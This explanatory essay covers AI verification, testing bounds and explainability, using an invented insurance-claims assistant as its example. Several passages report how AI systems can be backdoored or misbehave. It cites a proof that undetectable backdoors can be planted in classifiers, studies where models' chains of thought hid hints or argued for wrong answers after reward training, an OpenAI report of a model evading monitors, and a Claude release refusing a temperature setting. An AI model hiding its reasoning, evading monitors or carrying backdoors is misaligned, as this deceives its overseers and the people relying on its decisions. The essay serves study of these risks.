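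Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do in mathematics. This would be especially valuable for tools like Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code and which came second with no incorrect results. Even with checked proofs, inputs very close to a boundary may make a network behave differently from what was proved, because many verifiers prove results for exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

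### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a classifier gets right and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change to the input would alter the answer. It is usually well below ordinary accuracy, as in the competition's figures for several image classifiers. The permitted change is measured as the number of steps, out of 255, by which every colour value may move.

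| Images | Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. On CIFAR-10 with two steps, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but the verifier ran out of time on far more of its cases. If we count the unsettled cases first as failures and then as successes, the share of images on which the network is right and stable lies between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network could therefore be more stable.

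The figures also omit an earlier loss of ordinary accuracy, caused by training these networks to be easy to certify. Networks trained only for accuracy score well over 95% on CIFAR-10, so a buyer who wants a certificate for changes of eight steps currently gives up a great deal of performance.

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks, because it only requires running them. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, no change to the input shorter than

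r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.7%, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2, so r is 1.

We can only estimate p from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation: Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one of their smoothed networks had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% against changes of length 0.5. Moving one colour value in one pixel by half its range, for example, is a change of that length. The noise has to be numerical, so the method does not transfer directly to the wording of a claim.

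### Why some proofs are out of reach

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that could verify every network quickly could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates this connection with 100 long lists of yes-or-no conditions, each translated into a network whose output can reach 1 only if some setting of the variables satisfies the whole list. Four tools solved all 100, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many easy instances. However, no tool is guaranteed to give an answer in reasonable time for every network.

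How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is built. Another entry in the competition, Relusplitter, rewrites a network as one that computes the same outputs but is harder to verify. It can therefore be practical to prove one network safe but not another that behaves identically.

Faster tools would not help where nobody can write the specification. The requirement "The assistant never cites a clause that is absent from the customer's policy" is exact, and a program that looks up each cited clause can enforce it whatever the language model writes. But under its contract, the assistant must also reach the decision that the policy requires. Specifying that would mean defining "sudden damage" and "reasonable care" exactly for every accident that can happen in a house.

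### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to such open-ended tasks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a rule against harming people, the specification would need formal definitions of harm and causation, and the world model would have to predict which actions lead to harm.

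The guarantee can be an absolute proof, an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computation. If one specification would be too crude, the designers could use several, or a probability distribution over many. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover all relevant future effects and, if possible, err on the side of overestimating them.

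Advocates of proof mainly argue that testing cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare AI safety with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of civil engineering helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory more than it supports proof, since engineers also test their materials and build in wide safety margins.

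Andrew Dickson set out the main objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the two. Nobody has detailed enough rules to model a human body or a society, or could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to apply them. Overestimating the possible effects of an action partly answers this objection, but if the model allows for almost any consequence, the verifier can approve hardly any actions.

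Somebody must also check the world model against observations, which again assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow systems whose physics is well understood, such as the controller of an aircraft. It is much less convincing for general-purpose assistants, although the risks from very capable general systems are a large part of its motivation.

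### What a clean test supports

If a system fails on each case with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

Suppose the assistant, without its lookup program, decides 3,000 made-up test claims and never cites a clause that does not exist. The insurer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If the assistant handles 100,000 claims a year, it could still invent almost 100 clauses a year. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The insurer would need three million trials without a failure to conclude that the rate is probably below one in a million.

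Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. If each mile counts as an independent trial, the confidence in that bound is about 63%. At 95% confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles.

Independent safeguards can reduce the number of trials needed. If two components each fail at most once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in a million. But independence is hard to establish. Two models trained on similar text may both misread the same unusual claim. Showing directly that they almost never fail together would again take millions of trials.

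All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Suppose one claim in 100,000 mentions a particular kind of boiler, and the assistant always decides these claims wrongly. A test with 3,000 claims has a 97% chance of containing none of them, so the assistant would probably pass. The bound of 0.1% would be correct as long as the mix of claims stayed the same. But if the manufacturer announced a fault and thousands of owners claimed at once, the assistant would decide all their claims wrongly.

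Using a system can change the cases it has to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them, which would make the million safe miles a poor guide to later safety. An attacker changes the cases on purpose by repeating any misleading input the test missed.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A dishonest supplier can exploit this weakness. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a supplier can plant a hidden backdoor in any classifier. With a secret key, the supplier can slightly change any input to reverse the classifier's answer. Without the key, an efficient tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers has a negligible chance of telling the altered classifier from the original.

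"Efficient" means that the tester's work grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key. The theorem also assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can forge efficiently. Much of the internet's security already relies on that assumption, so it would be difficult to avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting the assumption.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which a tester who sees the whole model and its training data still cannot detect the backdoor. It applies only to certain training methods that rely heavily on random choices, and it further assumes that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve. This result limits proof as well as testing. If an honest network is stable but no efficient method can distinguish it from an unstable, backdoored one, then an efficient verifier that never certifies an unstable network cannot reliably certify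 the honest one.

The theorem concerns flaws that someone has deliberately hidden using cryptography. It does not show that accidental faults are equally hard to find, and it does not rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it. In the stronger result, the supplier plants the backdoor by tampering with the random choices made in training. A buyer who could confirm where those choices came from would have a defence that examining the finished model cannot provide. This is one reason to verify how a supplier made a model as well as what the model does.

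### Claims that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) ask how outsiders could check what AI developers say about their systems and their conduct. They call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if evidence and arguments can bear on how likely it is to be true. This standard is looser than formal proof, but it covers questions that no proof about a network can settle, such as whether a company tested its product before selling it. Brundage and colleagues compare trust in AI developers with air travel, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions more than on the manufacturer's publicity.

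They recommend ten mechanisms, each of which would support different claims. The examples below apply them to the invented insurer and its supplier.

| Mechanism | A claim that it could help an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Third-party auditing | The assistant decided 92% of the past claims correctly |
| Red teaming (organized attempts to cause failures) | Specialists tried to mislead it and reported what worked |
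| Rewards for finding bias or safety flaws | Outsiders have had a reason to look for faults |
| Sharing of incidents | The supplier has disclosed the failures that it knows about |
| Audit trails | A certain version rejected a certain claim on 3 March |
| Interpretability research | The assistant does not rely on the customer's postcode |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | The supplier never saw customers' names |
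| Secure hardware | The model that ran is the one that the auditor examined |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Training used no more computing than the supplier reported |
| Computing power for academics | Independent researchers can repeat the supplier's tests |

Several of these mechanisms depend on one another. An auditor's report is of little use if the supplier can change the model afterwards, and secure hardware gives little assurance if nobody has audited the model it protects. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification needs to be combined with oversight that aligns developers' incentives with the public interest.

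Audit trails need protection from the organizations that keep them. The insurer could compute a cryptographic hash of each day's log and deposit it with an outside body. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log, so an auditor could later confirm that the log had not changed since the deposit. The hash would not show that the entries were true when the insurer wrote them.

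### Proof that a given model produced an output

Cryptography can also connect an output to the model that produced it. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds the supplier to one set of model weights without revealing them. With each output, the supplier can include a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produced it from the stated input. A checker can verify the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the supplier.

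The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described zkLLM, which could prove in under 15 minutes that one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters was computed correctly. The proof was under 200 kilobytes, and a checker could verify it in seconds. Without a proof, such a pass takes roughly a second or less on similar hardware, so proving it took very roughly a thousand times as much work. Many commercial models are far larger.

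At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 claims would take 2,500 hours of machine time. The insurer could reduce this by asking for proofs only when customers dispute a decision, if the supplier had kept the old weights and the exact inputs. Secure chips can instead sign a statement of which program they ran, usually with little loss of speed, but the checker then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences against tampering.

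Either method would show that the decision came from the model the insurer paid for rather than a cheaper substitute, but it would not show that the decision was right or that the input described the damage accurately.

### The Verifiability Gap

Most organizations that rent a language model have no such proofs, and their records may not be enough to reconstruct a past decision. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a preprint from August, calls this shortfall the Verifiability Gap. It belongs to a single decision, and depends on who is checking it, what standard of evidence they apply, and how long after the decision they do so:

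gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

A system with more authority needs more verification. An assistant that rejects claims, for example, needs more evidence behind it than one that only summarizes them. How well a system can be verified depends on explainability, a faithful account of why it decided as it did, and reproducibility, the ability to reconstruct the process. Han's term thus includes explainability, which most of the official lists treat as a separate requirement.

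To make the formula usable for calculation, Han proposes measuring information in bits. Suppose that eight equally likely sequences of steps could have led the assistant to reject a claim, and that the differences between them matter to the auditor. A record must then contain at least three bits to identify the right sequence, since 2³ = 8. As Han points out, a gap of zero by this count is necessary but not sufficient for reconstructing a decision, because the three bits could be about something irrelevant, such as the weather.

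Han's experiments test reproducibility, mostly on 32 constructed financial cases. In the first experiment, four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spread over 185 days, decided the same cases with the same instructions. The first two releases gave the same usual verdict in every case. The third and fourth each differed from the first in three cases, though not the same three, and every change was towards caution. The latest release also rejected requests to set its temperature to zero, so the user could no longer control the randomness of its answers. An insurer that relied on such a model could lose the ability to reproduce last year's decisions even if it changed nothing in its own software.

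Keeping the same release did not guarantee reproducibility either. A dated version of a smaller Claude model, running on its supplier's servers at temperature zero, varied from its usual verdict in 1 of 320 runs. A small model on a local computer, also at temperature zero, never varied. Han treats the one different verdict as a counterexample to any guarantee, not an estimate of how often verdicts change.

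Another experiment varied the number of AI agents that passed reports to one another before the last one gave a verdict. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a chain of ten agents each gave the same verdict every time it was given the same case, but the two agreed with each other in only 16 of the 32 cases. A record of such a system therefore needs to include the arrangement of the agents as well as the name of the model.

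When users could not fix the temperature, longer chains sometimes looked more reproducible because they gave the same verdict to different cases. As the chain grew from five to 40 agents, the average share of runs that gave the usual verdict rose from 75% to 87.5%, but the system became much worse at distinguishing between cases. With 40 agents, its usual verdict was to escalate all eight of the money-laundering cases, including ones that a single agent had cleared.

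These are small experiments by a single author, and they do not measure whether any explanation was faithful. They give good reason to keep more than the final verdict, but less reason to treat the ability to rerun a system as essential. Accident investigators do not need to repeat a flight if the recorder has preserved what happened. Similarly, a proof that certain weights produced a certain output would remain valid after the supplier withdrew the model.

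Han proposes three ways to close the gap: give the system less authority, keep an accurate record of each step, or preserve the model and the data so that someone can run the system again. An insurer that rents its model depends on the supplier for the third. It can still save every input, policy version and intermediate report itself, and require an adjuster to approve any rejection it could not later support with evidence.

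## Explainability: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A record of a decision can show what the assistant received and what it answered, but not why it gave that answer. The insurer can ask the assistant for its reasons and will get a fluent reply. The reply is faithful if it matches what produced the decision, and plausible if its audience finds it convincing. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

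*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a case in which the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition competition often identified horses by a copyright mark, because many of the horse pictures carried one. Neither the organizers nor the entrants noticed for years. An explanation that pointed to the animal's mane and legs would have been plausible but false. The true explanation was useful because it looked absurd. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, so a method that always produced sensible-looking reasons would get high ratings while hiding the faults that the insurer most needs to find.

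Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A complete list of a network's calculations would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the easier an explanation is to grasp, the more detail it leaves out. Any usable explanation is therefore faithful only for certain questions.

### Five kinds of explanation

| Kind | What it takes in | What it gives out |
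|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | a model, one case and a baseline to compare it with | a number for each feature of the case |
| Stand-in model | a model's outputs on many cases | a simpler model that imitates it |
| Counterfactual | a model and one case | a similar case with a different output |
| Stated reasoning | a question to a language model | text that sets out steps or reasons |
| Internal analysis | a model's weights and the values it computes on the way to an output | concepts inside the model and their effects |

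The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a case with n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. The formula amounts to switching the features from baseline to actual one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature i switches.

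Suppose a small program, with invented figures, scores how likely an insurance claim is to be invalid. A customer has reported her loss late and has no receipt. The baseline is a prompt claim with a receipt, which scores 10%. Lateness alone would raise the score to 20%, a missing receipt alone would raise it to 40%, and the two together raise it to 90%. Lateness adds 10 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted second, so its attribution is the average, 30 points. The missing receipt adds 30 points if it is counted first and 70 if it is counted second, so its attribution is 50. The two attributions sum to 80 points, the difference between her score of 90% and the baseline of 10%.

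These numbers divide up the credit for the score, but they don't predict what a change would do. If the customer had reported promptly and still had no receipt, her score would have fallen by 50 points, not 30.

Stand-in models imitate the original but are simple enough to read. LIME, a popular method from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. A stand-in can agree with the model and still depend on different features. In the competition's pictures, for example, a stand-in that relied on riders would often have agreed with a classifier that relied on copyright marks. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a stand-in gives a wrong account of the original wherever the two disagree, and that if they always agreed, one could use the stand-in instead.

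A counterfactual describes a change that would have altered the result. If the insurer rejects every claim that scores above 50%, at least two changes would have got the customer paid. Reporting promptly would have lowered her claim's score to 40%, and keeping the receipt would have lowered it to 20%. Anyone who can run the program can confirm both, but somebody has to choose which one to tell her, and neither shows how the program computes its scores.

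The same model produces both the decision and the stated reasoning, which may only justify an answer the model had in effect already reached. Examining the model's internals avoids relying on its own account but requires access to its weights, which an insurer that rents its model usually lacks.

### The change test

A tester can check the faithfulness of all five kinds of explanation in the same general way. She changes whatever the explanation identifies as important and sees whether the output changes. She also needs a control, since any change might disturb the output.

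Suppose the insurer collects 100 decisions in which the assistant named one fact as decisive, such as the house having stood empty for two months. (These figures are invented too.) An adjuster changes that fact in each claim, and 62 of the decisions change. She then goes back to the original claims and changes a comparable fact that the assistant did not name, such as the age of the boiler, and 15 decisions change.

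The gap of 47 points is too large to be luck, since the Wilson intervals run from 52% to 71% for the named facts and from 9% to 23% for the others. The facts the assistant names influence its decisions more than comparable facts it leaves out. But fewer than 62% of its explanations may be faithful, because some of those decisions might have changed after any edit. If every edit would change 15 of the 100 decisions regardless of its content, the named fact would account for 47 of the other 85, or about 55%.

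The 15 changes in the control have two possible explanations. Ordinary variation between runs could explain most of them, since the repeated runs of the 500 claims implied that 6% to 12% of decisions would differ between two runs of the same claims. Or some of the facts that the assistant didn't name may have influenced its decisions, in which case its explanations were incomplete. The insurer can distinguish between these possibilities by also rerunning the original claims unedited.

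The 38 decisions that stayed the same are not all cases of false explanation either. A customer may have both reported a leak late and left the house empty, and either fact may be enough for a rejection. If the assistant gives the empty house as its reason and the adjuster changes only that fact, the claim is still rejected because of the late report. To find out whether the empty house played any part, she would have to change both facts together and then each on its own.

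Unnatural inputs can distort the test's result in either direction. If the adjuster changes "empty" to "occupied" but leaves in a sentence about the neighbour who discovered the leak weeks later, the assistant may change its decision because the claim now contradicts itself. That would make an unfaithful explanation look faithful. The assistant may also infer from the neighbour's story that the house was empty and keep its decision, in which case a faithful explanation would look unfaithful. The control corrects for this only if its edits are equally unnatural.

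The same problem arises with images. Testers often grey out the pixels that an explanation highlights, which gives the classifier an image unlike anything in its training data. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues avoided this by greying out the highlighted pixels throughout the data and retraining the network, so that its training included grey patches. Several popular attribution methods identified important pixels no better than a random choice. However, a retrained network may learn to use other pixels, so their test is better at showing which pixels carry information than which ones the original network used. The insurer can solve the problem more easily by having the adjuster rewrite the whole claim consistently and ask a colleague whether it reads like a real one.

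### Maps that survive the loss of the network's knowledge

Saliency maps are attributions for images, with the most important pixels coloured in. Adebayo and co-authors tested them in 2018 by changing the model instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, then recomputed the maps. A map that reflects what the network learned should look quite different afterwards.

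According to Schuster and Boge, most kinds of map looked strikingly similar before and after, but the original results were more mixed. Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel, did change. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation still traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. Such maps look convincing because people also recognize objects by their outlines.

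Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which SHAP and LIME rarely gave matching explanations. Both may still be correct, because LIME describes how the model behaves near a case, while SHAP compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. But software often presents both as a list of "important features", and an adjuster who gets two different lists can't tell from them which one is relevant to her question.

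### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at questions people commonly use them to answer. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients moves gradually from the baseline to the case and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature on the way.

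A user of the method wants to know how the model's output would change if one feature moved a little from its present value. For instance, would a slightly higher credit score help a loan applicant? The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the user is asking about.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough to include one that behaves in any given way inside that range and is piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviour.

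Under these conditions, any rule for answering the question from the attribution alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the question is whether the output falls or rises as the feature rises. Sensitivity is the chance that the rule returns "falls" when the output does fall, and specificity is the chance that it returns "rises" when the output does rise. Each is measured on the model in the family for which it is lowest. A coin toss scores 50% on both, which already reaches this limit.

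A program whose score depends only on the size of a claim shows why. Suppose it gives a baseline claim for £1,000 a score of 10% and the claim being explained, for £5,000, a score of 40%. Completeness fixes the attribution at 30 points, the difference between the two scores. But the score might rise steadily with the size of the claim, or it might climb to 60% at £4,000 and then fall. Asking for slightly more than £5,000 would raise the score in the first program and lower it in the second, yet both have the same attribution. The proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours that a user might want to distinguish. It gives each model the required behaviour in a range around the claim being explained, then adjusts its scores outside that range so that the attributions match.

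A 2021 study in *Nature* by Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to examine eligibility criteria for cancer trials, and inferred that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on how the treatment influenced survival. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature with an attribution of zero can still affect the output. The medical conclusion may still be correct, but it needs support from another analysis.

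The theorem is about the worst case, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, five of them tables of figures on subjects such as credit approval and wine, and three collections of images. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks to similar accuracy and picked 20 test examples. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time across a small range and recording the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

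Simple models can have this problem too. For a family of one-feature formulas far too simple to satisfy the second assumption, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. But the usual methods all recover a linear model's behaviour correctly, and the gradient is enough to answer questions about tiny enough changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model many times. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds at all when a feature moves by up to δ, and cares only about responses of at least ε. If the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, n random queries never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real response with probability

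1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect it 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. The insurer's change test is a small version of this approach, which is a reason to prefer the test to a table of attributions.

Dividing credit among individual features is also difficult when the features are related. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes giving the whole group a single score. For the late claim without a receipt, such a method could report that the two facts together added 80 points. This would be less misleading than two separate scores, because half of the increase occurs only when both facts are present.

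### Criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge argue that explanations are hard to check because the right one is usually unknown, and that researchers often judge a new explanation method by standards chosen to suit it. They propose two criteria that can be applied without knowing the right explanation.

Explanation method robustness concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for clearly different ones. If d′ measures the distance between two cases, including their outputs, and d measures the distance between their explanations X, then

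- d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε should imply d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ
- d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) > ε′ should imply d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) > δ′

where the user chooses the four tolerances to suit the context. Explanatory robustness concerns several methods with the same goal. They should agree about the same case and should not also agree when each is explaining a different case. Schuster and Boge want each method to pass on its own before anyone compares it with others, since several bad methods may agree by accident.

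Existing methods have failed in each of these ways. Adding a constant to every input made several kinds of saliency map point to the wrong features, even though the network's predictions did not change. Rudin showed nearly identical maps for two very different predictions about the same picture. The maps that stayed much the same after a network's weights were randomized fail the second condition when it is applied to whole models instead of individual cases.

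Schuster and Boge accept that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and they leave it to later experiments to find out how often robust explanations are correct. A faithful explanation may even fail the first condition. Suppose a program rejects claims above £10,000 if they lack a surveyor's report, and smaller claims if they are late. Two late claims without a report, for £9,999 and £10,001, are almost identical and are both rejected, but for different reasons. A faithful method would explain them differently and so fail the condition. The criteria are therefore better used as warning signs than as requirements for every good explanation.

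### Hints that models use but do not mention

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, and many researchers take these at face value. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way of interpreting the model. The share was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for those on autonomous systems. *Unreliable narrators*, an article from the Canadian research institute Amii, likens such reasoning to what a tutor might tell a student, which makes it plausible whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

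In 2023, Turpin and co-authors tested whether the chain of thought (CoT) that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote gave the real reasons for their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions. In some tests, the questions followed worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Both changes led the models to choose more wrong answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The forum essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that the experiment refutes a naive picture in which the question produces the stated reasoning and that reasoning alone determines the answer.

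This is the reverse of the change test, in which the insurer changes a fact that the assistant named and hopes to see a different decision. Turpin and co-authors changed something that the explanations omitted, so any effect on the answers showed that the explanations were incomplete.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Chen and co-authors asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or a file that appeared to contain the marking key. They measured how often a model acknowledged the hint when it switched to the hinted answer, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. Across six kinds of hint, the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. When the hint suggested that the model had obtained the answer improperly,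 the rate was 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The researchers also trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often argued for the wrong answer. *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful*, a commentary on the paper, suggests that "falsification" may be a better word for this than the usual "reward hacking". Training on harder problems, where written reasoning is more useful, at first made models acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

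A commenter on the forum post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* objected that the omitted reasoning in these tests was minimal. A model can notice a marking key without writing anything down, but it may need to write down intermediate results to work through a plan with many dependent steps. The commenter concluded that developers could still learn a lot about dangerous plans from stated reasoning, even if it omits simple influences.

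METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether a model's stated reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor the model in practice, a lower standard than containing everything relevant. It compares this reasoning to a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. METR repeated earlier tests of whether models reveal their use of hints, with hints of varying complexity. It found that when a hint was too complicated to use without written steps, the steps almost always revealed its use.

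The reply is a persuasive defence of monitoring, but it offers much less reassurance to the insurer's customers. If the assistant tends to approve claims that arrive on a solicitor's letterhead, it can notice the letterhead without writing out any steps. Its stated reasoning might contain only sound remarks about the policy, and a developer looking for elaborate plans would rightly find none. But a customer whose claim the assistant rejected might have been paid if she had hired a solicitor, and she could not learn that from the reasons she received.

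### Monitorability

Monitorability is how reliably someone can detect a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, by reading its stated reasoning or watching what it does. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful in every detail, as long as it reveals what the monitor is looking for. In 2025 researchers from several organizations, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a paper on using stated reasoning to oversee AI agents. They called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

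OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, has since provided evidence of that fragility. It reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. The fuller system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and finds it at most output lengths.

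OpenAI adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. Both findings are reassuring about Astra's conduct so far. However, if a model's written reasoning reveals less, developers need to rely more on other evidence to conclude that it behaves well. OpenAI concludes that they need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

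Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes researchers' alarm at Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. The researchers feared that other companies would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was visible, though they did not necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

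### Reading a model's internal values

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies Anthropic's Claude models with a new technique, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a pattern makes the model more likely to write, on average, either immediately or later.

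Let h_ℓ be the numbers at layer ℓ and h_final those at the last layer. The researchers calculate how a small change in h_ℓ would affect h_final at the same position in the text and at every later one, and average this over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the numbers from a new text by J_ℓ estimates their eventual effect on the last layer. The model's final step, which turns numbers into scores for words, converts this estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts is meant to pick out concepts the model could put into words, not only those it is about to mention.

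For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left everything else the same, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this type, the exchange produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the animal patterns worked earlier in the network than exchanging the answer patterns, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the pattern for "spider" already contained some of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth.

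A second control used a different method to find the pattern for each unspoken concept, then split that pattern into the part that the lens can read, about 10–15% of the pattern, and the remainder. Exchanging the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and exchanging the remainder changed it in 28%. When the researchers exchanged the remainder but held the readable part at its original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. Most of the pattern's influence on the answer therefore came from the small readable part.

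Another experiment shows why finding a concept inside a model is not enough to explain an output. Claude performed several tasks involving a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of them. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answer when the researchers asked which language the passage was in. When they asked for a famous author in that language, the replacement changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor who only observed the concept in the lens would have wrongly concluded that it explained the continuation.

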